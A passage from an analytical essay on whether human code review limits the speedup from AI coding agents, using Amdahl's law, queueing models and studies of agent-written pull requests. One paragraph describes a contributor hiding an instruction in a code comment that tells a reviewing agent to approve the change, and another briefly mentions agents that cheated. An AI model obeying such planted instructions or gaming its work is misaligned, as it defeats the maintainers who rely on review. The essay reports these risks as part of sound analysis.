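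Large collections of machine reviews don't yet show how much the blind spots overlap. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined many AI reviews of agent-written pull requests, but it describes what the reviewers wrote without assessing whether they were right. It lists correlated failures as something still to be tested. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) uses a better measure. It compares the program's correctness before and after the review, and counts fixes and newly introduced faults separately.

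### Comparison with human reviewers

Advocates rightly reply that human reviewers miss a great deal too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that 40% or more of AI-generated programs contain security flaws, and concludes that human validation is an absolute necessity. But the flaws show only that something has to check the code, not that a person would do it better than a machine. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a paper by Czerwonka and colleagues that Monperrus cites, suggests that people often review code badly.

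Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test in which Claude, had it reviewed every change, would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. The checks in use at the time had missed all of these bugs, which suggests that people and machines miss different things and is a reason to use both. The test can't show that Claude is the better reviewer overall, because it left out the bugs that people caught in review, which never became incidents.

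People also have one advantage that more capable models may not remove. A contributor can hide an instruction in a code comment that tells the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus admits that no defense fully solves this problem and that human reviewers don't have it. The problem is most serious in open source, where strangers submit code and where he also expects agents to relieve overworked maintainers.

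### Unwanted changes and selected successes

A change can pass every test and still be something nobody wanted. StrongDM and OpenAI deal with this by having people decide what they want earlier, when they write the specification or acceptance criteria. This works for wishes that somebody wrote down. Lopopolo says that for Codex, knowledge in chat threads or people's heads might as well not exist, so his team keeps copying it into the code base. According to the post that Second Thoughts quotes, the engineers on Scion very often had to tell Claude "no" because it broke basic constraints of the system or over-engineered parts for hypothetical problems.

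Monperrus would leave such questions to design documents and separate architecture reviews, because reviewers of single PRs mostly comment on small things. He has a point about the comments, but Lamb's fellow maintainers at DataFusion read a series of patches that each looked reasonable on its own, and learned from them that subqueries needed a new design. A project that stops reading patches needs another way to notice such design problems.

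All the success stories come from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents they praise, and StrongDM urges other teams to adopt its method. Companies that tried this and gave up have little reason to say so. The OpenAI and Scion projects also started with new code and expert engineers, and few teams have either. The accounts include embarrassing details, such as the cheating agents and the lost Fridays, which makes them easier to believe as descriptions of what happened, but they don't show how often the method fails.

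### Results that would count against machine review

One spectacular failure would prove little, because software that people reviewed also has them. The Claude Code team could learn more by comparing the rate of incidents per change in the files that only Claude reviews with the rate in the same files when people reviewed them too. A clear rise would seriously weaken the case for removing human reviewers, even at a company with every reason to make machine review work.

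Monperrus's plan also depends on agents correctly identifying which changes need a person. It would fail if the reviewing agent had confidently rated most of the changes that later did harm as low-risk. His remedy for shared blind spots would fail if models from different companies missed largely the same defects. And if code bases maintained only by agents became steadily harder to change over several years, the answer to Lopopolo's open question would be that a person should have been reading the code.

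## How far human review limits the total speedup

Lamb and Monperrus disagree about who should review code, but both think human review now slows the whole process. How much it can slow the process depends on how long review takes compared with the rest of the job and on how many people are allowed to review.

### Amdahl's law

The basic rule comes from computer design. By 1967, people had predicted for over a decade that large gains in speed would require many linked computers. Gene Amdahl of IBM replied in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that about 40% of the instructions in real programs did "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which apparently had to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve the housekeeping but almost certainly couldn't cut it to a third. Even if everything else took no time, such a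 machine would be only five to seven times as fast. Amdahl concluded that faster parallel processing achieves little unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

Amdahl made this argument in words, without the formula that now bears his name. To derive it, suppose that a job takes time *T*, and that a share *f* of this time goes to a step that becomes *s* times as fast. That step now takes *fT*/*s*, while the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speedup:

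*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks toward zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

Suppose a code change takes ten hours: seven to write, two to review, and one for everything else, such as agreeing on the change and releasing it. If a coding agent makes the writing ten times as fast, writing takes 0.7 hours and the whole job takes 3.7, so the job is 2.7 times as fast. Even instant writing would leave three hours of other work, which limits the total speedup to about 3.3 times. An agent that writes a hundred times as fast as a person would bring the team just under that limit.

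If AI-written code takes 20% longer to review, the total rises to 4.1 hours and the speedup falls from 2.7 to 2.4. Slowing the agent from ten times human speed to about six times would have the same effect. A developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-assisted change typically took three to four times as long as generating it. That is one person's estimate, but the ratio in the example is similar, at 2.4 hours of review to 0.7 hours of writing.

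The total speedup depends heavily on how much of the job's time was originally spent writing. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which is about AI in chip design, works through a case where writing takes 20% of the time. Writing 20 times as fast then makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and even instant writing would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

Review can also take too small a share of working time to limit output much. In the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues, it took about 8% of developers' time. If all their other work had taken no time, their output could have grown more than twelvefold before review filled the week. In practice, the time needed for meetings, design and testing would have limited output long before that.

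### Who may review

Amdahl's formula describes the time one job takes. It also applies to a team's total output if the same people write and review, because they can move hours from one to the other. A team of ten with 300 working hours a week finishes 30 changes at ten hours per change and 81 at 3.7 hours. The team gets the full speedup of 2.7, but code review grows from 20% to 54% of its time.

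Many projects can't shift hours this way, because only a few maintainers may approve changes. Suppose those maintainers have 80 hours a week for review and each review takes two hours, so they can review 40 changes a week. Before the team used the agent, it produced 30 changes a week, which took only 60 of those hours to review, so nobody noticed the limit. With the agent, output can rise by only a third, however fast the writing gets. The team could write about 130 changes in its other 220 hours, but if it did, the backlog would grow by about 90 changes a week.

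The table shows the number of changes completed each week under both arrangements.

| Situation | All ten may review | 80 reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 30 | 30 |
| Writing ten times as fast | 81 | 40 |
| Writing ten times as fast, review 20% slower | 73 | 33 |
| Writing ten times as fast, review twice as fast | 111 | 80 |

With only 80 reviewer hours, a modest rise in review time removes most of the gain, and halving review time doubles the output. Both changes have much less effect on the team in which everyone reviews. An open-source maintainer and a company engineer could therefore accurately report opposite experiences with the same agent.

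### Waiting for a reviewer

These calculations are based on work arriving evenly. In practice, several pull requests (PRs) may arrive in one hour and none in the next, and some take much longer to review than others. A queue therefore forms well before the reviewers reach capacity.

In the simplest queue model, PRs arrive at random at an average rate of *a* a day, and one reviewer takes them in order and can handle an average of *m* a day. If review times also vary at random, the average time from submission to decision is *W* = 1/(*m* − *a*). If the reviewer can handle ten a day and receives eight, the average wait is half a day. If submissions rise by 19%, to 9.5 a day, the wait quadruples to two days, even though the reviewer still has 5% of the day free. At 12 a day the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by an average of two PRs a day and the wait keeps getting longer.

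Amdahl's formula ignores time spent waiting in a queue. If a change takes ten hours of work but spends two weeks in a queue, saving six hours of writing barely affects when users get it. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes a similar point about fixed review slots, where writing faster saves no time if the work would have been ready before the slot anyway.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if submissions keep growing while reviewer hours stay fixed, reviewers must admit a shrinking share of submissions to stop the backlog from growing without bound. If submissions double every year, the share has to halve every year. A project that follows Lamb's plan to send reviewers fewer PRs therefore has to keep reducing the share it sends them. DataFusion's cap on open PRs per outside contributor, for example, won't be enough if the number of contributors keeps growing.

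AI can lengthen the average wait even when it reduces the average human time per task, according to the queueing model in *Queue & AI* (2026). This can happen when the time needed varies more from task to task. Suppose tasks reach one person at random, eight every ten hours on average, and each takes exactly one hour by hand. The average task then waits two hours before the person starts on it. With AI, nine tasks in ten need half an hour of human time, but one in ten goes wrong and needs five hours. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 57, but the average wait rises to about four and a half hours because each five-hour task delays every task behind it.

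In the same model, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing the AI's work and repairing the errors that reviewers miss takes less human time than doing the task by hand. Suppose a maintainer could write a fix in an hour. Reviewing an AI-written PR with the same fix takes 50 minutes, and there is a one in ten chance that the reviewer misses an error that later takes two hours to repair. The PR then takes an average of 62 minutes of human time, so the maintainer would do better to write the fix.

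### When another step is slower

People who hold the third view accept this arithmetic but doubt that review is the step that limits output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) uses Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, which says that a process produces more only if its slowest step speeds up. The paper treats review as that step. But if the ten-person team can think of only 35 worthwhile changes a week, or can safely release only 35, being able to review 80 won't increase its output.

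Deciding what to build may well be the slowest step. A team that chose its problems better would send reviewers fewer of the misdirected PRs that Lamb complains about. The developers interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* said the bottleneck was moving to review, but the paper also found that specification quality mattered more than before. After Lopopolo's team at OpenAI handed code review to agents, checking outcomes became the team's bottleneck.

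*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of the speedup in coding reaches the end of the process. It covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises while they work, and agents that work alone. It matches each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many developers who now seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the percentage increase in each measure 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the sum of the unrounded effects of all three generations.

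| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits (recorded changes) | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| PRs opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not reported | 30 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by as much as 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 180% includes autonomous agents and the 30% doesn't. Without agents, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases.

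The study attributes the shrinking gains to "human bottlenecks", but it doesn't separate the effect of review from other causes. It counts the PRs that developers opened and doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing them. Some of the largest losses occur before a PR is open, and another developer normally starts reviewing only after that. Autocomplete users, for example, changed 228% more lines but opened only 11% more PRs. Part of this loss may just be wordier code.

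Review could explain some of the loss after that point, but so could testing, integration or the decision about when to release. Releases also vary in size, so a project that publishes one every month may put more changes into each. The paper's count of merged pull requests on public GitHub projects rose far above its earlier trend from 2025 onward. Reviewers, or developers merging their own work, evidently let many more changes through.

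Demirer and colleagues also estimate how well abundant code can make up for scarce human effort at the next stage, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, a process needs the two in fixed proportions, and at one or above, enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25. With the study's other fitted value, a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output, unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by at most 59%. But they fitted both values to five results for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, and they call the exercise suggestive. The model also holds human effort at later stages fixed, like the 80 reviewer hours, whereas developers can use some of the time they save to review code.

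The strongest evidence for the third view comes from how software fared after release. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number rose more slowly in Google's and Chrome's stores. But in all three stores, each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier groups had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These apps had already passed any required review, so faster review could only have added more apps that hardly anyone uses.

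However, the data don't show whether the extra apps were poor or users had no attention to spare. If the apps were poor because nobody had examined them properly, that is an argument for more review. The paper also has barely a year of data on apps launched since agents became common, and it leaves out software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses. Demand is less likely to be the limit there, because a known user has often asked for the change.

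A team can usually see which step is slowest by looking at where work waits. An extra hour of review helps release more changes when finished changes are waiting for review, but not when approved changes are waiting for release or reviewers are waiting for something worth reading.

### Economic models of scarce checking

Some economists expect checking to limit the whole economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying is an expert's wage, multiplied by the delay before anyone can know whether the result was right, and divided by the expert's experience. The delay is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture investment. If the delay is the same, an expert with three times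 the experience and four times the wage costs a third more per check.

In the model, agents do useful work only on tasks where they cost less than people and verification fits the budget. The economy's capacity for measurable work is *T* + *vL*, where *T* is the time people spend on such work, *L* is the labor that agents could supply, and *v* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value that AI creates, but this equation doesn't show that. If *v* stays the same, doubling the agents' labor doubles the verified work, and the equation doesn't subtract any hours for checking it. The paper also assumes an elasticity of one between measurable work and the human judgment that complements it, while Demirer and colleagues find a ceiling only with an elasticity below one. The cap therefore has to come from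 something else. Rising demand could raise experts' wages until fewer tasks fit the verification budget, but the size of this effect depends on how quickly other people can learn to verify.

The model is more convincing about the tasks that fail the second test. When agents are cheap but checking their work is too expensive, a company profits from using the work unchecked and leaves others to bear much of the risk. Review then limits the amount of checked work, but not the total amount people use. Maintainers who approve PRs on an agent's word, as Lamb suspects some do, may already be avoiding the limit.

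*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a long series of small decisions. For a fixed share of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to say. The person also checks the output and corrects mistakes. Total human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the task. One simulation measured effort in units, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision, and assumed the person had to specify 30% of decisions. A more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but a task twice as large still took twice the effort.

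Liang admits that this result follows from the simulation's assumptions, so the simulation can't confirm it. The growth could be slower if the agent learned during the task, or if one high-level decision settled many small ones, as DataFusion's general design for subqueries is meant to do.

With Liang's settings, specifying what the person wants accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36, correcting errors for about 0.04 and checking for only 0.02. With better agents, most of the remaining human work is deciding what to build, as the third view of where the limit lies predicts. But the figure for checking depends on a value Liang chose, and it would be much higher for a reviewer who had to study each decision closely.

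### Sharing review out or speeding it up

All these limits hold only if review time per change and the number of reviewers stay roughly the same, and a team can alter both. In the ten-person example, a rule about who may approve changes limited output to 40. Allowing everyone to review raises it to 81 without making anyone faster.

There may be good reasons for the rule. Reviewers need to know the system, and Catalini and colleagues stress that such experience comes from years of doing the work, so a project can't replace it with more hours from beginners. They also fear that agents will take over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. Training more reviewers also takes existing reviewers' time, so if a project is already overloaded, its queue will get longer before it gets shorter.

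Sharing the work across a team saves elapsed time but not labor. In Liang's model, a team of the best size can finish a task four times as large in twice the time, but it spends four times as many human hours on it. This may be enough for a project whose users are waiting, but it doesn't help a project whose volunteers have no more hours to give.

Speeding up review saves labor too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* recommends stricter specifications, so that agents write less code with fewer defects, and calls AI-assisted review and automatic checks equally important. Somebody still has to decide what counts as correct, but Liang accepts that the human effort of checking may stop growing with the size of the task when tests or formal proofs can settle whether the result is correct.

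The third view becomes stronger the better this works. If review in the ten-hour example also became ten times as fast, the change would take 1.9 hours and the speedup would rise from 2.7 to 5.3. The one hour of other work would then take up more than half of the total, and it would limit the speedup to ten even if writing and review took no time.

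## How much reviewer labor one approved decision takes

The ten-hour example assumed two hours of review for each change and left out the changes that reviewers rejected. When most proposals are bad, the rejected ones can take more review time than the accepted ones. The labor per approval is therefore the total time people spend reviewing, including on rejected proposals, divided by the number of proposals they approve.

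### Counting the rejections

Suppose *N* proposals arrive and reviewers accept a share *p* of them. An accepted proposal takes an average of *t*ₐ minutes to review, and a rejected one takes *t*ᵣ. Reviewers then spend *pNt*ₐ minutes on the proposals they accept and (1 − *p*)*Nt*ᵣ on the ones they reject. Dividing the sum by the *pN* approvals gives the labor per approved decision:

*L* = *t*ₐ + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *t*ᵣ

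The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of rejected proposals for each accepted one. Suppose reviewers need 40 minutes for a proposal they accept and 10 minutes for one they reject. *L* is then 42.5 minutes if they accept 80% of proposals, 70 minutes if they accept 25%, and 130 minutes if they accept 10%. In the last case, they spend 90 of the 130 minutes on proposals they reject.

Both averages must count every reviewer and every reading. If *k* reviewers each spend *f* minutes on the first reading and *g* minutes on each later one, a proposal that goes through *r* rounds takes *k*(*f* + (*r* − 1)*g*) minutes. For example, two reviewers who each need 30 minutes for the first reading and 10 for the second spend a total of 80 minutes on a change they accept in the second round. If one of them can reject a bad proposal alone in 10 minutes, *L* at 25% acceptance is 110 minutes. If both must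 spend 10 minutes on each bad proposal, *L* is 140 minutes. A team that requires two approvals can therefore save time by bringing in the second reviewer only when the first is inclined to accept.

The formula doesn't measure whether the decisions are any good. Someone who approves everything unread has an *L* close to zero.

### What a filter can save

Suppose a filter screens 100 proposals before review. Ten are good, meaning that reviewers would accept them, and 90 are bad. The filter removes 80% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. That leaves 18 bad proposals and an average of 9.5 good ones, so *L* falls from 130 minutes to 40 + (18/9.5) × 10, or about 59. The reviewers' total time falls from 1,300 minutes to 560, but the filter rejects, on average, one good proposal for every 200 submitted.

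The same filter is hardly worth using when most proposals are good. With 80 good and 20 bad, it lowers *L* only from 42.5 minutes to 40.5, and it discards four good proposals along with 16 bad ones.

No filter of this kind can bring *L* below *t*ₐ. Even a perfect one would leave reviewers with all the good proposals, and each of those still takes 40 minutes. To get lower, a project has to make good proposals quicker to review or turn away the ones that look slow to review. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) work on predicting review effort in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. Turning away slow proposals would lower the average, but the project would have to do without those changes or review them later.

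The 59-minute figure is also optimistic, because the bad proposals a filter catches most easily are probably the ones a person would dismiss fastest. Suppose the 72 that the filter removes would have taken five minutes each and the 18 that it misses take 30. The average over all 90 is still 10 minutes, but *L* falls only to about 97 minutes.

Many pull requests (PRs) are rejected for reasons other than obviously bad code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Peralta and colleagues, who found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected agent-written PRs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Ehsani and colleagues, who found that most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the PR, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. Software can detect a failed test, but predicting that a reviewer will lose interest would be hard. In the example, a filter that caught every clear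 failure and nothing else would lower *L* from 130 minutes to about 98.

### Waiting time and working time

The formula uses the minutes a reviewer spends working, but most published figures are for elapsed time. A pull request that waits three days may take ten minutes to read.

*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures of review time at Meta. "TimeInReview" is the hours a change spends waiting for a reviewer or under review, excluding the time its author spends reworking it. "TimeSpent" is the time reviewers spend on the change's review page. In one experiment with 12,500 authors, some changes went to a whole team as usual, while for others the system also named one person, picked at random from its top three recommendations. Naming a person cut TimeInReview by 11.6% but did not significantly reduce TimeSpent. The paper gives only relative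 changes, with no figures in minutes.

Different measures of elapsed time can move in opposite directions. According to *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022), an earlier study of the FreeBSD operating system found a median of about six hours to the first response and 23 hours to a resolution. The newer data showed four hours to the first response but 54 hours to the merge. Some of the time to merge comes after acceptance, when the reviewers have finished.

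Much of the recent evidence about AI-written code measures elapsed time, which can rise even if reviewers spend no more time reading. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites figures from the software analytics company Faros AI, in which median review duration rose by 441.5% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, cites a report by another vendor, LinearB, in which AI-assisted PRs waited more than 16 hours for a reviewer to start, compared with about 200 minutes for human-written ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that AI-written PRs at one company took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

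The time a PR is open is an upper limit on how long any one person can spend reviewing it, unless they read the code before it was opened. Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written PRs had a median merge time of roughly 20 minutes in May 2025, so a typical one got at most about 20 minutes from any single reviewer. By early 2026, the median had risen to two or three hours. The share of repositories that merged all their agent-written PRs without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. People were evidently reviewing more of these PRs, but a limit of two or three hours is too loose to tell us much about how long they spent.

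### How fast people read code

The best-known reading rates come from Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarizes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months, ending in May 2006. Software recorded the hours they spent. The article advises reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line in changes longer than 200 lines, and the article sets 400 lines as the absolute maximum.

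These are recommendations, and actual rates varied widely even between similar reviewers with similar files. The developers reviewed 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 per review, which is more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few reviews were very large or many reviewers read more than the recommended amount at once.

At 400 lines an hour, the median Google change of 24 lines would take less than four minutes to review. Google figures from Sadowski and colleagues imply a much higher average. More than 25,000 developers made about 20,000 changes each workday, or about four per developer per week. If each developer spent 3.2 hours a week reviewing, Google used about 48 minutes of review per accepted change. This is a rough estimate of *L*, because the hours presumably include time spent on changes that Google never accepted. If only half of the developers were active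 in a typical week, the estimate would still be 24 minutes.

Part of the gap arises because total labor depends on the average size of a change, and a few large changes can raise the average far above the median. A reviewer also needs time to find out what a change is for, however few lines it touches, so dividing lines by a reading rate underestimates the work on small changes.

The calculation fails on large changes for a different reason. Reviewers observed for *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) read smaller changes, of up to 176 lines in six files, from start to finish. They divided larger ones into chunks or let the difficulty of the code guide their reading. Some projects try to keep changes below that size. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a limit of 100 lines for stable releases of the Linux kernel, and advice from Google that 100 lines is usually reasonable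 and 1,000 usually too large.

We know less about reading rates for AI-written code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Anyone who used the full ten minutes allowed per file read about 460 lines an hour, near the top of the range recommended after the Cisco study. But the researchers set that time limit, and they left out tests and links to other files.

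In one experiment, researchers labeled some human-written code as AI-generated. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had that label, and on one complex 25-line passage they spent 15 seconds, or 60%, longer. Many said they had been more thorough, but their eye movements showed no closer reading. The 60% counts only the time their eyes rested on that passage, so a whole review may not take 60% longer. Because people wrote all the code, the experiment also can't show whether AI-written code is harder to follow.

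Reviewers seem to divide their time differently when a PR is AI-written. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by the time they took, with 1 taking the most. Running the code rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written PRs to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell from 5.25 to 6.06. Reviewers who run more code may well need longer, but ranks don't measure total review time.

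Surveys of weekly review hours aren't enough to calculate *L* either, because that also requires the number of changes approved in those hours. *ReviewRanker* (2023) cites an average of four hours a week at Microsoft and five in open source. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of respondents spent up to five hours a week.

### How often agents' changes get in

Acceptance rates are much easier to find, because GitHub records them. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected more than 456,000 PRs by five coding agents into the AIDev dataset. They compared 7,122 of these, from projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), with 6,628 human-written PRs from the same projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) used 33,596 agent-written PRs from a later version of the dataset. In the table,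 all columns except the last come from Li and colleagues. The hours are elapsed time, and PRs neither accepted nor rejected were still open.

| Author | Accepted | Rejected | Median hours to acceptance | Median hours to rejection | Accepted, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 | 27.6 | not reported |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 | 2.4 | 82.6% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 | 1.8 | 59.0% |
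| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 65.2% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 | 93.9 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 | 4.6 | 43.0% |

The later study found higher merge rates for every agent, but it also includes less popular projects, which may be less strict. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) gives an overall merge rate of 71.5% for the later sample. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the PRs in that sample, and the other four agents together had a merge rate of 51%. Both samples date from 2025, so neither describes today's agents.

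Some decisions also took far longer than the median. In the later sample, a decision on a Codex PR took a median of less than an hour but an average of 19.4 hours. Copilot's turnaround is measured from when the agent opens the PR, before it has finished the work, so it includes some of the agent's working time.

The acceptance rate depends on more than the agent. In the later sample, reviewers accepted 84% of documentation changes but 55% of performance improvements. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that reviewers accepted 33% of agents' performance fixes in repositories that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent-written PRs, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude had the highest acceptance rate, ahead of Codex. To estimate *L*, a project should use its own record instead of a published average for its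 agent.

At rates like these, rejections add little reviewer time if they are quick. Devin had about one rejected PR for each accepted one. If an acceptance takes 40 minutes and a rejection takes 10, *L* is 50 minutes for Devin, compared with 42 for human authors. Low acceptance becomes a serious burden only when the rate falls much further, as in the 10% example, or when rejections are slow.

Rejections may be slow. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that about 40% of closed PRs written by people with AI received a review or comment from someone other than the contributor, compared with 21% of merged ones. If a rejection also took 40 minutes, *L* for Devin would be about 80.

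Many accepted PRs show no sign that anyone reviewed them. In the later sample, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of agent-written PRs and visible human participation in only 15.9%. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 75.3% of the human-written PRs in their comparison, so the pattern isn't limited to agents. Someone may still have read the change before merging it. But if nobody did, counting these PRs as approvals makes *L* understate the labor an actual review takes.

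### A low and a high estimate

As of 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of reviewer time or cost per merged AI-written change. Epoch AI has asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's Codex repository without AI, but those estimates cover only the work of writing the changes. To estimate the work of reviewing them, we have to combine figures from different sources.

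None of the studies gives separate working times for accepted and rejected changes. If both take *t* minutes, the formula simplifies to *L* = *t*/*p*. The low estimate uses Google's median change and the fastest recommended reading rate. The high estimate uses the slowest recommended rate and 400 lines, because Hyrax, using LinearB's data, reports that a quarter of AI-assisted PRs are larger than that. The acceptance rates are those of Codex and Copilot in the later study. Both estimates assume one reviewer who reads the change once.

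| Input | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 24 | 400 | 16.7 |
| Lines read per hour | 500 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Acceptance rate | 82.6% | 43.0% | 1.9 |
| **Minutes per approved change** | **3.5** | **186** | **53** |

The size of the change accounts for most of the gap, a factor of almost 17, while reading speed and acceptance rate together account for a factor of about three. LinearB's data would give a lower acceptance rate, since only 32.7% of AI-assisted PRs were merged within 30 days. But Hyrax attributes this to PRs going stale without review, and a PR that nobody opens takes no reviewer time.

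Splitting a 400-line change into four lowers *L* per change, but the labor for the whole feature stays the same or rises, because reviewers still have 400 lines to read and now have four changes to understand. They may, however, find more defects in the smaller pieces. Labor falls only if the agent solves the problem with less code or the author makes the code easier to check. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand. Reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes, and AgileConnection concludes from a sample of 300 that the authors had already found and fixed them while going back over their work. An agent can write the annotations too, but the benefit came from the author rechecking the code.

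The low estimate is almost certainly too low for an average, since Google apparently spent 24 to 48 minutes of review per change when its median change was 24 lines. Google's range is the only one here based on total hours of review, although it describes human-written code from a decade ago. Mergify's engineers each open 2.7 PRs per working day. Reviewing them would take nearly 11 hours a week per engineer at 48 minutes each, but only 47 minutes a week at three and a half minutes each. A company that records time on the review page, as Meta does, could find out which figure is closer by dividing a month's total by the number of changes merged.

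## What happened to review inside companies

Companies rarely publish how long their reviewers spend on a change, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows the review records of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of twice as many merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer, with the help of AI. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, people commented on about a fifth of its PRs, down from about two-fifths.

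### Output under the mandate

The November 2026 version of the study covers 196,212 PRs and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It uses logs from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, to identify when each developer started using AI. It then compares the change in each developer's monthly PRs after that date with the change in colleagues' PRs over the same months.

Suppose a developer goes from 20 PRs a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues who haven't started go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.1, so the method's estimate of AI's effect is 1.5/1.1, or a factor of about 1.36. Holidays and pressure from the target don't change the estimate as long as they affect everyone equally.

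The method assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed as the colleagues' output did. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted the tools, which supports the assumption. But if people started using AI and resolved to work harder in the same month, the method would attribute the effect of the extra effort to the tools.

Average output rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 PRs per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but how much of the increase AI caused is much less certain. The researchers' main estimate of the gain within developers is a more conservative 1.46-fold. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The researchers are less sure of that second part, because productive developers may use the tools more. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not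 yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Splitting work into smaller PRs, which a public target tempts people to do, can't explain the increase in PRs at this company. The median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Features and bug fixes increased faster than PRs as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Longer PRs don't prove that developers got more done, because AI-written code may be wordier.

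The company was also a favorable place to adopt AI because it had many new repositories and no cap on tool budgets. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was only 12% and not statistically significant. The researchers regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. PRs per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, so spending per PR rose more than tenfold. The April spending works out to about $19 per PR, excluding Cursor. At $100 an hour, that pays for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, while a change at Google apparently took 24 to 48 minutes of review a decade ago. Where people still review carefully, their time may cost more than the tool that writes the code.

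Few companies spend this much. The April figure works out to about $56 per active day. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, a Finnish article on LinearB's data, puts the token cost for the heaviest users at $35.20 per coding day. Their cost had risen almost 75% in three months, while the median hardly changed.

### Who reviewed the extra code

AI came to write about 90% of the company's PRs, and their total number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The total rose more than output per developer because about 1.5 times as many developers were submitting PRs. The number of reviewers also rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

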